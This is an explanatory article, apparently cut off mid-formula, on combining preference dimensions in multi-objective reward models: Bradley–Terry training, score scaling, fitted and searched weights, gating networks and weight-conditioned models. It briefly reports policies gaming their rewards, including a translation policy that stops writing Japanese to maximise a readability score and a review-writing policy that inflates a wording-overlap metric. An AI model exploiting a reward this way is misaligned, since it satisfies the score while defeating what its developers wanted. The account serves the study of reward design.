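# Interpolating preference weights in multi-objective reward models

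## Reward models with several preference dimensions, and three meanings of interpolation

A reward model scores answers to a prompt to predict which ones people prefer. It stands in for human judges during the training of a language model, when far more answers need judging than people could read. The language model that writes the answers is usually called the policy.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, write the objective as the policy's average score minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The penalty is needed because reward models make mistakes, and with enough optimisation the policy drifts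 towards answers they overrate, such as repetitive or formulaic text. Best-of-n takes less compute. It leaves the policy unchanged, samples n answers from it and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

Preference-based reward models are no longer the only common way to compute rewards for training language models. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers often reward the checked result directly. For open-ended tasks, many now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model judges one by one, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based models apply broadly but need preference data and can be opaque, while checkable rewards are reliable only where a check exists. Rubrics still have the weighting problem.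 In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the final score is a weighted average of yes-or-no verdicts, and someone has to choose the weights beforehand.

Scoring several qualities separately is useful because an answer may be better in one way and worse in another. For example, a refusal may be harmless but useless, and a long answer may be correct but tiresome. Each quality on which people rate or compare answers is called a preference dimension. A head is an output of the reward model that scores one dimension, and several heads usually share one underlying network.

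### Learning from pairs and from ratings

The most common training data are pairs: a prompt x, two answers, and a label for the one that a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(x, A) − s(x, B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal scores get a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice people actually made:

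Bradley–Terry loss = −log σ(s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, 0.69 when the answers are level and 2.13 when the chosen answer trails by 2, so pairs in the wrong order dominate training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure. One reason, noted in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), is that a term depending only on the prompt cancels out of the difference, so it changes no preference probability. A score is therefore informative mainly in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

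The alternative is to learn from ratings. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, has ratings from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A model with one head per dimension learns to reproduce such numbers by minimising the squared error, where sₖ is the score from head k and rₖ is the rating on that dimension:

Multi-head loss = Σₖ (sₖ(x, y) − rₖ)²

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a widely used model of this kind, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They used ratings from eight datasets to fit a single linear layer that converts the network's internal representation of a prompt and its answer into 19 scores. They argue that converting ratings into pairs discards information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression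 for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, adds that pairwise training penalises a good answer that narrowly lost just as it penalises a very bad one.

Pairs have the advantage of being easier to collect in bulk. Zhang and colleagues observe that models trained on scarce ratings often score answers less well than models trained on large sets of pairs, and they train a Bradley–Terry head and a set of rating heads together on one shared network. It is not obvious which kind of target is better even when ratings are available. Lee and colleagues prove that for linear models neither wins everywhere: learning from rating differences within a prompt removes errors that affect all answers to that prompt alike, but it can make the estimates noisier. (Their pairwise method uses squared error on the differences, so the result bears on the Bradley–Terry loss by analogy only.)

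*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes separate helpfulness and harmlessness datasets that have no common scale. For helpfulness, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, so anyone using both datasets has to reverse one set of labels. Neither dataset records how much harmlessness a person would give up for a given amount of help.

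The standard test of a finished reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. For M test pairs:

Pairwise accuracy = (1/M) × the number of pairs with s(x, chosen) > s(x, rejected)

Random guessing gets 50% on *RewardBench* (2024), the benchmark that many of these models report. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), mostly asks for the one right answer among four, where guessing gets 25%, so percentages on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but changes the Bradley–Terry loss and the balance between score and penalty when a policy trains on the model.

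### The space of weight vectors

To rank answers, a model with several heads has to end in one number. The usual way is a weighted sum:

s(x, y; w) = Σₖ wₖ sₖ(x, y), with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

The weight vector w sets how much each dimension counts. With two dimensions, the possible weight vectors form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a single number λ specifies a vector's position on it. With three dimensions, they form a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one dimension, as in (1, 0, 0). One dimension has zero weight along each edge, and all three have equal weight at the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The set of possible weight vectors is called a simplex, whatever the number of dimensions. Developers may choose the weights by hand or learn them from data.

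Papers on the subject often report that "uniform" weights did best, but the term can mean either equal weights or uniform sampling of weights. Equal weights are a single point at the centre of the triangle. Uniform sampling draws a new weight vector for each training example, with all vectors equally likely, so training covers the whole triangle. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compares uniform sampling with sampling concentrated towards the centre or the corners. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "uniform weighting" to mean applying equal weights to the already trained heads of a reward model, without sampling weights during training.

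*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "uniform" weights in both senses. Its training objective draws weight vectors uniformly from the simplex, but the row labelled "Uniform" in its comparison of weights is the single vector (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The two procedures have the same expected loss in this case and differ only in sampling noise, because the average of uniformly drawn vectors is the equal-weights vector, the loss is linear in the weights, and the network in the paper's formula does not receive the weight vector as an input. Uniform sampling can teach a model something that equal weights cannot when the model receives the weights as an input and can learn to change its output with them.

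### Three operations under one name

"Interpolating" between preference dimensions can mean combining scores, training on intermediate weights, or averaging model parameters. The three methods apply at different stages and can give different results from the same weight vector.

Combining scores takes place after training. The weighted sum above merges the outputs of the trained heads, using some intermediate w. Li and colleagues do this with ten safety rules, each with its own head. Changing w requires no retraining because the network stays the same.

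Training on intermediate weights changes what the network learns. In the simplest version, a developer computes a weighted rating for each answer, labels the higher-rated one as preferred and trains on the resulting pairs. Wang and colleagues mention that a common way to turn UltraFeedback into pairs is to average its four ratings, which amounts to training on equal weights. A more ambitious version, the conditioned reward model, takes the weight vector as an input and changes its scores accordingly. *PARM* (2025) uses one such model in place of several separately trained reward models whose outputs had to be combined at the time of use. *UniARM* (2026) also uses one model, but feeds it a weighted mixture of vectors, each encoding a description of one dimension.

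A reward model can be conditioned on examples instead of explicit numbers. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), the model receives demonstrations, some favouring an answer and some favouring a refusal. As the share favouring an answer rises, the model becomes more accurate on prompts where it should score an answer higher and less accurate on prompts where it should score a refusal higher. This is direct evidence that changing a reward model's input can move it along a trade-off.

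Averaging parameters combines the learned numbers inside separately trained networks. Machine-learning papers usually call these numbers "weights" too, which causes much of the confusion. Given one model per dimension with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on, a developer computes Σₖ wₖ θₖ and runs the result as a single model. *LEMUR* (2026) uses "weight interpolation" in this sense, for policies that control a simulated running robot, and reports that the averaged policies were poor compromises. For linear heads on the same frozen network, averaging parameters gives the same result as combining scores. In deeper networks whose parameters differ throughout, the results may differ.

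### Where the verdict flips

Suppose answer A beats answer B by 2 on helpfulness and loses by 1 on harmlessness. With weight λ on helpfulness and 1 − λ on harmlessness, A's margin over B is

2λ − (1 − λ) = 3λ − 1

which is zero at λ = 1/3. Below that the weighted score favours B, above it A.

| λ (weight on helpfulness) | Margin of A over B | Bradley–Terry probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
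| 1/4 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

In general, if A wins by a on one dimension and loses by b on the other, the preference flips at λ = b / (a + b). This point depends on the units of each score. Doubling the harmlessness head's scores moves it from 1/3 to 1/2, even though no opinion about either answer has changed. With three dimensions, the flip point becomes a straight line across the triangle of weights, with A ahead on one side and B on the other.

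The example also shows that intermediate weights may have little effect on training. If the developer turns weighted ratings into plain "A" or "B" labels, this pair gets the same label at λ = 1/2 as at λ = 1. Moving from helpfulness alone to equal weights changes a label only if its flip point lies between the two settings. Labels that keep the probability (0.62 versus 0.88) would preserve the difference.

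When A leads on both dimensions, no choice of weights can put B ahead, because a sum of positive margins with non-negative weights never turns negative. Accuracy can therefore change with the weights only through pairs on which the dimensions disagree, and for fixed heads the share of such pairs is a ceiling on the difference between any two weight vectors. (Retraining on new labels is looser. The labels change only on the disputed pairs, but the network that learns from them may shift its scores elsewhere.)

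Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured that share in two public datasets, leaving out ties. In HelpSteer, which has human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favour different answers in 2.7% of pairs. Helpfulness disagrees with coherence in 6.7% of pairs, with complexity in 20.2%, and with verbosity in 22.6%. In UltraFeedback, which has ratings from GPT-4, helpfulness disagrees with each of the other three dimensions in 16% to 19% of pairs. If two heads ranked answers exactly as the HelpSteer raters did, reweighting helpfulness against correctness could change accuracy on the HelpSteer pairs by at most 2.7 points. Real heads make errors and may disagree more often than the raters, so the ceiling for an actual model has to be calculated from its own scores.

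The more preference dimensions there are, the more likely it is that two of them will disagree about which answer is better. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, count a pair as conflicting when any two dimensions favour different answers. They argue against discarding all such pairs because they found that doing so can remove useful training signal and make the resulting policies worse.

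### Evidence from policies and evidence from reward models

That last finding concerns policies, as does much of the evidence on preference weights. Lee, Cho and Park train a policy on weighted rewards. Sun and colleagues, Tsoi and Dönmez, and Vu and colleagues use variants of direct preference optimisation, which applies a preference loss to the policy itself and uses the change in the policy's probabilities as the score. The formulas look almost the same as those for a reward model, so it is easy to apply a result about one kind of model to the other without noticing. Each result below is labelled with the kind of model it concerns.

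Reward-model studies usually report pairwise accuracy, whereas policy studies score the answers that the policy writes, which can be bad for reasons unrelated to the weights. Tsoi and Dönmez found that all their UltraFeedback policies did worse than the starting model on the second dimension, at every weight they tried. Some of these policies wrote answers averaging around 970 words, and more than 95% of the answers repeated some run of four words. Suppressing repetition during generation, without any retraining, raised the scores on both dimensions by 0.10 to 0.15.

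## Putting the scores on one scale and combining them

A weight means little until the heads have comparable spread. Suppose a reward model has a helpfulness head whose scores have a standard deviation of 4, and an independent harmlessness head whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. At equal weights, the variance of the total is

(1/2)² × 4² + (1/2)² × 1² = 17/4

and helpfulness supplies 16/17 of it, about 94%. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the total agrees with the helpfulness head on which of two answers is better 92% of the time. It agrees with the harmlessness head 58% of the time, not much better than chance. Equal influence takes weights of 1/5 and 4/5, in inverse proportion to the standard deviations.

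Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a general version. When a developer simply adds several rewards, the correlation between reward k and the total is

(σₖ² + Cₖ) / (σₖ σ_total)

where σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k and Cₖ is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards. For uncorrelated rewards this is just σₖ / σ_total, so the reward with the largest spread dominates. The same thing happened to policies that they trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. For a model called Sarashina, the readability scores varied more, and readability rose from 0.70 to 0.86 while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62. A Llama model eventually stopped writing Japanese and paraphrased a source sentence in English, which got 0.99 for readability. When the researchers standardised each reward before adding,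 Sarashina improved on both measures, to 0.69 for accuracy and 0.76 for readability.

Ranking depends on how much scores vary among answers to the same prompt. A head might give every answer to a medical question the same high score and every joke the same low one. Its standard deviation over the whole dataset would be large, but it would never separate two competing answers. Calculating the standard deviation from score differences within prompts is therefore safer.

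Scores on the same rating scale can also differ in spread. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) published human ratings of about 21,000 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, all from 0 to 4. The standard deviation is 1.27 for both helpfulness and correctness, but only 0.65 for coherence.

### Standardising, ranks and min–max scaling

The usual remedy is to standardise each head's scores:

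zₖ = (sₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here μₖ and σₖ are the head's mean and standard deviation over a reference set of answers. Subtracting μₖ lowers both answers' scores by the same amount, so only dividing by σₖ can affect which ranks higher. According to *DVAO* (2026), policy training still usually uses a plain weighted sum of rewards, though standardising them first is a common alternative. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, standardises first because a high-variance reward can dominate even when the others have substantial weights.

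Standardising removes intentional differences in scale. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids it for that reason and divides all the reward terms by one common number, which preserves the ratios between them. Standardising can also amplify noise. Most HelpSteer2 answers are coherent (the average rating is 3.64 out of 4), and raters agreed much less about coherence (kappa 0.43) than about helpfulness (kappa 0.79), where 1 is perfect agreement. Giving both ratings unit variance would roughly double the influence of coherence relative to helpfulness, including the influence of the noise in its ratings.

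Some methods recalculate the mean and standard deviation for each prompt. With only two answers, the standardised scores are then always −0.71 and 0.71, whether the original gap was 0.01 or 3. It also matters whether the algorithm standardises the rewards before or after adding them. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, where one answer earns neither reward. If the algorithm adds the rewards first, the other answer gets 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. If it standardises each reward first, earning both gives 1.41. Policies that Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the second way did better at tool use, mathematics and coding. Standardising only the total, as Wang, Dong and colleagues did before reinforcement learning, does not change the balance between the heads.

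A developer can avoid units by having each head rank the candidate answers, then averaging each answer's ranks. Wang, Dong and colleagues did this to choose among 16 candidate replies using two reward models and a language model's log-likelihood, which have no common unit. But ranks discard the margins between scores, so a close second counts the same as a distant one. The result also depends on the other candidates. Suppose the helpfulness head ranks A above B and the harmlessness head ranks B above A, so that they tie. If the developer adds an answer C that ranks between them on helpfulness and last on harmlessness, A ranks first and second while B ranks third and first. A then wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

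Min–max scaling maps the lowest possible score to 0 and the highest to 1:

zₖ = (sₖ − minₖ) / (maxₖ − minₖ)

Wang, Xiong and colleagues rescaled ArmoRM's training ratings to a common range because some ran from 0 to 4 and others were true-or-false labels. This equalises the ranges but not the spreads. After rescaling, an evenly split true-or-false label has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the coherence ratings in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, have a standard deviation of 0.19. If the minimum and maximum come from observed scores, one extreme score also squeezes all the others together.

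None of these methods deals with correlation. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94. If two of three standardised heads are correlated that strongly and the third is independent of both, the equally weighted total has a correlation of 0.88 with each of the correlated heads and only 0.45 with the independent one, because the sum counts nearly the same quality twice. Paruolo (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, reports the same problem in the Human Development Index and in university league tables, where the declared weights were often far from each indicator's actual influence. The correlations also often meant that no non-negative weights summing to one could produce the stated importance.

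### Equal weights and weights fitted to preferences

Equal weights, wₖ = 1/K for K dimensions, need no preference data and cannot overfit. Their weakness is that the list of dimensions settles the weights. A developer who splits correctness into accuracy and completeness has doubled the number of shares it gets, perhaps without meaning to. (Li and colleagues also do without preference labels, but give less weight to safety rules whose ratings have high entropy.)

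If people have also said which answer they prefer overall, a developer can fit the weights by logistic regression. With the heads fixed, and dₖ standing for answer A's lead over answer B on dimension k, the model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σₖ wₖ dₖ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the weights as the only unknowns. It has no constant term, because swapping A and B must turn P into 1 − P. The fit also adjusts for scale, because if a head's scores double, its weight halves and the predictions stay the same. With a penalty on large weights, the predictions do depend on scale, so the scores need scaling first. Correlated heads are the typical cause of failure. If two heads are nearly identical, weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all predict nearly the same choices, and a small sample isn't enough to distinguish them.

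Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, ran into several of these problems when they trained a policy to write peer reviews of scientific papers. They scored each review on nine measures. Eight reflect how much of the review consists of criticism, praise, suggestions and so on, and the ninth, METEOR, measures the overlap in wording between the review and the paper. They fitted the weights to human votes on pairs of reviews, with cross-validation on only 130 samples. Plain logistic regression gave criticism a weight of −0.20 and examples −0.74. They did not consider negative weights sensible and chose a model with non-negative weights and a third outcome for ties. After they rescaled the weights to total nine, METEOR had 8.67, suggestions 0.16, importance and relevance 0.11, and the other six measures 0.01 each.

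METEOR's weight of 8.67 overstates its influence because METEOR values are small. Human reviews averaged 0.026 on METEOR, compared with 0.558 on the measure for materials and methods. Even so, METEOR makes up about 79% of an average human review's weighted score. With equal weights, it makes up less than 1% of the score of reviews written by the equal-weights policy. The comparison between human-derived and equal weights was therefore largely a comparison between training on METEOR and training without it.

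The policy with human-derived weights raised METEOR from 0.022 to 0.063 and wrote long, redundant reviews. The equal-weights policy scored higher on the other eight measures. Taechoyotin and Acuna judged its reviews to be better, but they relied on their own reading, not a blinded comparison by other people. Each policy also did best on the reward it was trained on, as expected, so that result favours neither. These results suggest that a measure can predict people's votes on ordinary reviews and still be a poor target for training. Taechoyotin and Acuna point out that a perfect METEOR score would require a review long enough to contain the whole manuscript. I would not take the results as evidence for equal weights in general.

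They also tried to repair the plain regression by applying min–max scaling to the fitted weights, which moved all of them up until the lowest was zero. The weight for criticism went from −0.20 to 0.66, so a measure that had counted against a review now counted for it. The F1 score, which measures how well the model predicted the votes, fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Refitting the regression with the weights constrained to be non-negative avoids this.

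### Searching for weights on a benchmark

Grid search tries many weight settings and keeps the one with the highest pairwise accuracy on a set of preference pairs:

w* = argmax over w of accuracy(w)

Accuracy changes in jumps as the rankings of individual pairs flip, so gradient-based methods do not work on it directly. Trying many weight settings takes little compute because none requires retraining.

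Wang, Dong and colleagues trained reward models with five heads on networks of 340 billion and 70 billion parameters, then searched in steps of 0.01 for the weights that gave the best RewardBench score.

| Dimension | Weight, 340B model | Weight, 70B model | Standard deviation of ratings | 340B weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.38 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
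| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0.76 | −0.25 |

The last column only approximates each head's influence, because the heads' predictions may not have the same spread as the ratings. In the 340B model, coherence has a larger weight than helpfulness but probably less influence.

These weights lie outside the simplex. They do not sum to one, but this is harmless because rescaling the total changes no ranking. The negative weight on verbosity does affect rankings, because an answer can now score higher on some heads, lower on none, and still have a lower total. With the 340B weights, an answer that leads by 0.1 on correctness and 1 on verbosity, and ties on the other heads, changes its total relative to the other answer by 0.074 − 0.33 = −0.256. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity separately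 helps the model distinguish length from quality. The negative weight plausibly removes credit for length that remains in the other heads' scores.

The exact weights hardly matter. The 340B model's score of 92.0% fell by 0.1 points when the weights were searched in steps of 0.1, by 0.2 with whole-number steps, and by 1.0 with helpfulness alone. If each weight can range from −1 to 1, whole-number steps give only 3⁵ = 243 combinations, compared with about 330 billion at steps of 0.01. The whole-number search still achieved about four fifths of the gain over helpfulness alone.

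RewardBench served both to choose the weights and to report the result. A search favours weights that happen to suit the test pairs, so the reported accuracy tends to be too high, especially when a developer tries many weightings. Five weights are too few to fit 2,985 test items individually, so the inflation in the 92.0% is probably small. It matters more for the 1.0-point gain over helpfulness alone, because only the combined score was tuned on the test.

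A separate validation set removes this bias. The developer trains the heads on one set of data, chooses the weights on another, and measures accuracy once on a test set used for neither. All the answers to a prompt should be in the same set. HelpSteer2 reserves 5% of its data for validation, and the researchers used it to choose among saved versions of the network. That data alone would not have been enough to choose weights, because it rates five attributes but has no separate overall preference. When preference pairs are scarce, cross-validation can use the same pairs in turn for training and validation, as long as the final test pairs are kept out. Even then, weights tuned on one kind of prompt, such as everyday chat, may be wrong for another, such as medical questions, and testing on everyday chat will not reveal the problem.

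### Weights that depend on the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and much less in a mathematics problem. Their ArmoRM therefore has a gating network, a small network that takes the prompt's internal representation as input and outputs a weight vector g(x):

s(x, y) = Σₖ gₖ(x) s′ₖ(x, y), with every gₖ(x) ≥ 0 and Σₖ gₖ(x) = 1

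The model was built in stages, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 network that already worked as a Bradley–Terry reward model. This network stayed frozen while the 19 rating heads were fitted. No training dataset had ratings for all 19 dimensions, so the loss skipped missing ratings.

Next came a correction for length. Most heads gave higher scores to longer answers, and non-negative weights would have passed that bias on to the total. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head:

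s′ₖ = sₖ − λₖ s_verbosity

Each λₖ was chosen so that the corrected scores had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. In the total score, this correction acts much like HelpSteer2's negative weight on verbosity, but that weight came from a search on the benchmark, while λₖ comes from a correlation. The correction also removes credit for length where a longer answer is better. And the correlation can be zero over a whole dataset even if the scores favour long answers on some prompts and short ones on others.

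Finally, they froze the heads and trained the gating network with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets containing close to a million pairs in all. This step needed a learned multiplier on the score. The ratings run from 0 to 1 and the weights sum to one, so without the multiplier, the scores of two answers would rarely differ by much more than 1, and the predicted probability could hardly rise above 0.73 however clear the preference.

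ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in 2024, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its network and 89.3 for the 340B HelpSteer2 model, which is over forty times larger. (These totals include a fifth category at half weight, which HelpSteer2's own reported score of 92.0 leaves out.) Compared with the Bradley–Terry model, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on the difficult chat pairs and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on the easier chat pairs. It is unclear how much of this is due to the gating network, because ArmoRM added the rating data, the length correction and the gate together, and the published comparison doesn't include a version of the same heads with fixed weights.

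A gating network needs many more preference pairs than a single weight vector does, and they have to cover the kinds of prompt it will be used on. It may also learn spurious patterns in the training data. If most safety prompts come from one dataset with a recognisable style, the gate may respond to the style instead of the danger.

### What a fixed linear sum cannot express

In a linear sum, a high enough score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. With a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness and 0.1 on helpfulness, a helpfulness lead of more than 9 outweighs a harmlessness deficit of 1. If both scores lie between 0 and 1, a developer can make every harmlessness gap of 0.1 decisive by putting more than 10/11 of the weight on harmlessness. But then a gap of 0.1 between two safe answers also overrides any difference in helpfulness, because the weight is the same at every harmlessness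 score. A hard limit on harm should matter only near the limit.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) adds that a linear sum rewards improvement on an already satisfactory dimension as much as improvement on one that is unacceptably low. Economists face the same problem when they build composite indicators. Munda (2012), drawing on earlier work with Nardo, concludes that if the weights are meant to express importance, consistency requires a non-linear rule that does not let dimensions compensate freely for each other. The weights in a linear sum instead set how much of one score makes up for a loss of another.

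One alternative is to bend each score before adding. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses

Σₖ log σ(sₖ − cₖ)

where cₖ is a reference score. Each term levels off near zero once the score is well above the reference and keeps falling below it, so the sum works roughly like a logical AND. With references of 0, an answer that scores 0 on both of two dimensions gets −1.39, and an answer that scores 4 and −4 gets −4.04. A plain sum would call them equal. In the paper's experiments, the transformed sum produced better policies than the plain one with best-of-n, and also with reinforcement learning when the policy stayed close to its starting point.

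Liu and colleagues describe a stricter rule, in which one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold t. Applied to harm, it would be:

helpfulness term = s_help if s_harmless ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Researchers found that giving a difficult objective a larger weight did not always make a policy prioritise it, because the policy often went on maximising an easier one. Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one worked better. In a reward model, this can mean replacing the helpfulness score with 0 when the harmlessness score falls below a threshold. Helpfulness scores must then never be negative, or the replacement would raise the score of a harmful and useless answer. The harmlessness score must also have an absolute meaning. Scores from heads trained on ratings do, at least approximately, but Bradley–Terry scores only compare answers to the same prompt, so a threshold of 2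 could be strict for one prompt and lax for another.

ArmoRM's gate addresses the other limitation, that some dimensions matter only for some prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that one can infer which dimensions a human judge uses, and how much each counts, only from the prompt and both answers together, not from the prompt alone. They give the example of a factual question, where a polite but wrong answer should normally lose to a plain but correct one. I do not find the example convincing, since a fixed sum with a high weight on accuracy ranks these answers correctly. If both answers are equally accurate, the accuracy terms cancel and politeness decides. The argument is stronger where qualities interact. For example, detail improves a safe answer but makes a harmful one worse, even when both respond to the same prompt.

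They instead prefer a language model that writes a critique of the two answers before choosing between them, so it can pick its criteria for each pair. They accept that preset dimensions and weights suit tasks with clear rules, such as checking database queries or citations, and resist spurious correlations better than a plain Bradley–Terry model.

Weights that depend on which two answers are being compared can also produce circular preferences. Suppose three answers score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) on three dimensions, and each comparison puts most of the weight on the dimension with the largest gap. Then the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce these preferences, and best-of-n needs such a score to pick a winner.

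The main argument for fixed weights is that they are easier to inspect. A developer can read one short list of numbers and work out which disputed pairs it will decide, and in which direction. Wang, Xiong and colleagues make a related case for separate heads. In their example, a developer who finds that a score is 40% helpfulness and 60% length can see the bias and how to correct it. With a gating network, the developer has to repeat this check for different prompts, and with written critiques, for different pairs. The critiques may also be unreliable. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared them with human critiques and found flawed reasoning behind 20–30% of the correct verdicts, even from some of the strongest models they tested.

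## Choosing which weight vectors to train on

The choice of training weights matters most for reward models conditioned on the weight vector. An unconditioned model learns nearly the same ranking from uniformly sampled weights as from equal weights, whether it trains on ratings or labels.

### Models without the weights as an input

Suppose the model learns from ratings. For each answer, the developer draws a weight vector uniformly and uses the weighted rating Σₖ wₖrₖ as the target. Each weight averages 1/K, so the target averages r̄ = Σₖ rₖ / K, the equal-weight rating. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

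E[(s − Σₖ wₖrₖ)²] = (s − r̄)² + Var(Σₖ wₖrₖ)

The variance does not depend on the score s, so the best score is r̄. If an answer has ratings of 4 and 2, the targets range from 2 to 4 and the model learns 3. Sampling only adds noise to a target that the developer could have calculated directly. The argument depends only on the average of the weights, so it also applies when a developer picks one dimension at random for each example and trains on that rating alone. Training on a pool with equal numbers of ratings from each dimension therefore produces an equal-weights model.

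Labels need a different argument. The developer draws λ, works out which answer has the higher weighted rating, and records only "A" or "B". If A leads by a on one dimension and trails by b on the other, the flip point b / (a + b) leaves A ahead for a share p = a / (a + b) of the weights. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals p, which means

s(A) − s(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(a / b)

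The learned log-odds are positive exactly when a > b, which is also when equal weights favour A. In the earlier example, with a = 2 and b = 1, A wins for 2/3 of the weights and the learned log-odds are ln 2, or 0.69. Training on equal weights would label A as preferred every time and keep pushing the margin up. Sampling therefore reduces the margin without changing the winner. A developer who wants the smaller margin can use a / (a + b) as the target probability and avoid the sampling noise.

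That result holds for each pair separately. A model that gives every answer one score cannot always match the log-odds of all the pairs at once, and its best fit may differ from equal weights. For example, three answers rated (10, 0), (5, 4) and (4, 3) score 5, 4.5 and 3.5 under equal weights, so the first ranks highest. Under uniformly sampled weights, the first answer beats the second in 56% of draws and the third in 67%, while the second always beats the third. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by total wins, so the second answer ranks highest.

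With three dimensions, the match is only approximate even for a single pair. The weight vectors that favour A fill one side of a line across the triangle. Equal weights are the triangle's centre, so they favour whichever answer has the centre on its side. A line through the centre can split the triangle unevenly, with between 4/9 and 5/9 of the area on each side. Suppose A leads by 2.1 on one dimension and trails by 1 on each of the other two. Equal weights favour A by 0.03, yet B wins for 54% of weight vectors. Uniform sampling favours A only once its lead on that one dimension exceeds 2.41. When the two methods disagree, the answer favoured by uniform sampling wins for at most 5/9 of weight vectors, so the learned log-odds are at most ln(5/4), or 0.22, in either direction.

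Lee, Cho and Park prove a related result for policies trained with the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy. If such a policy ignores the weight vector, its optimum depends only on the average of the vectors sampled in training. An unconditioned reward model can likewise learn only one trade-off, so if uniform sampling appears to beat equal weights, the likely explanation is softer labels or chance.

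### Ways of making the score depend on the weights

The simplest way is to keep separate heads and apply the weights in the final sum during training too. In *LEMUR*, the reward model outputs a vector, and a weight vector turns it into one score inside the Bradley–Terry probability. Varied weights are useful here because head scores of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) all give a total of 2 at equal weights, and only comparisons at other weights distinguish them. The result is still a weighted sum, with the limits described above.

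A developer can also put the condition in the prompt. The reward model for InternLM2, a family of language models, was trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs in dialogue, poetry, coding, mathematics and other domains. Its developers wrote a different system prompt for each domain so that a single reward model could apply different standards. When they trained the policy, they added the relevant domain's prompt only to the reward model's input. Because the condition is a category and not a set of numerical weights, a developer can switch between standards, but the training does not define a point halfway between two of them.

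Policies often receive the preference weights as numbers. Lee, Cho and Park start the prompt with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and add a description of each objective. When they removed the descriptions, the policy covered less of the extremes of the trade-off. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024), the policy receives example comparisons instead of numbers.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts prompts with methods that build the preference weights into the network's parameters. One such method, *Panacea* (2024), conditions a policy by inserting the weight vector into the small trainable matrices that it adds to the network. Another, CLP, conditions a policy by combining several copies of some parameters in proportions that depend on the weights.

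*PARM* applies the idea to a reward model. Each adapted matrix of parameters is

θ(w) = θ₀ + c (B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(w)A₂)

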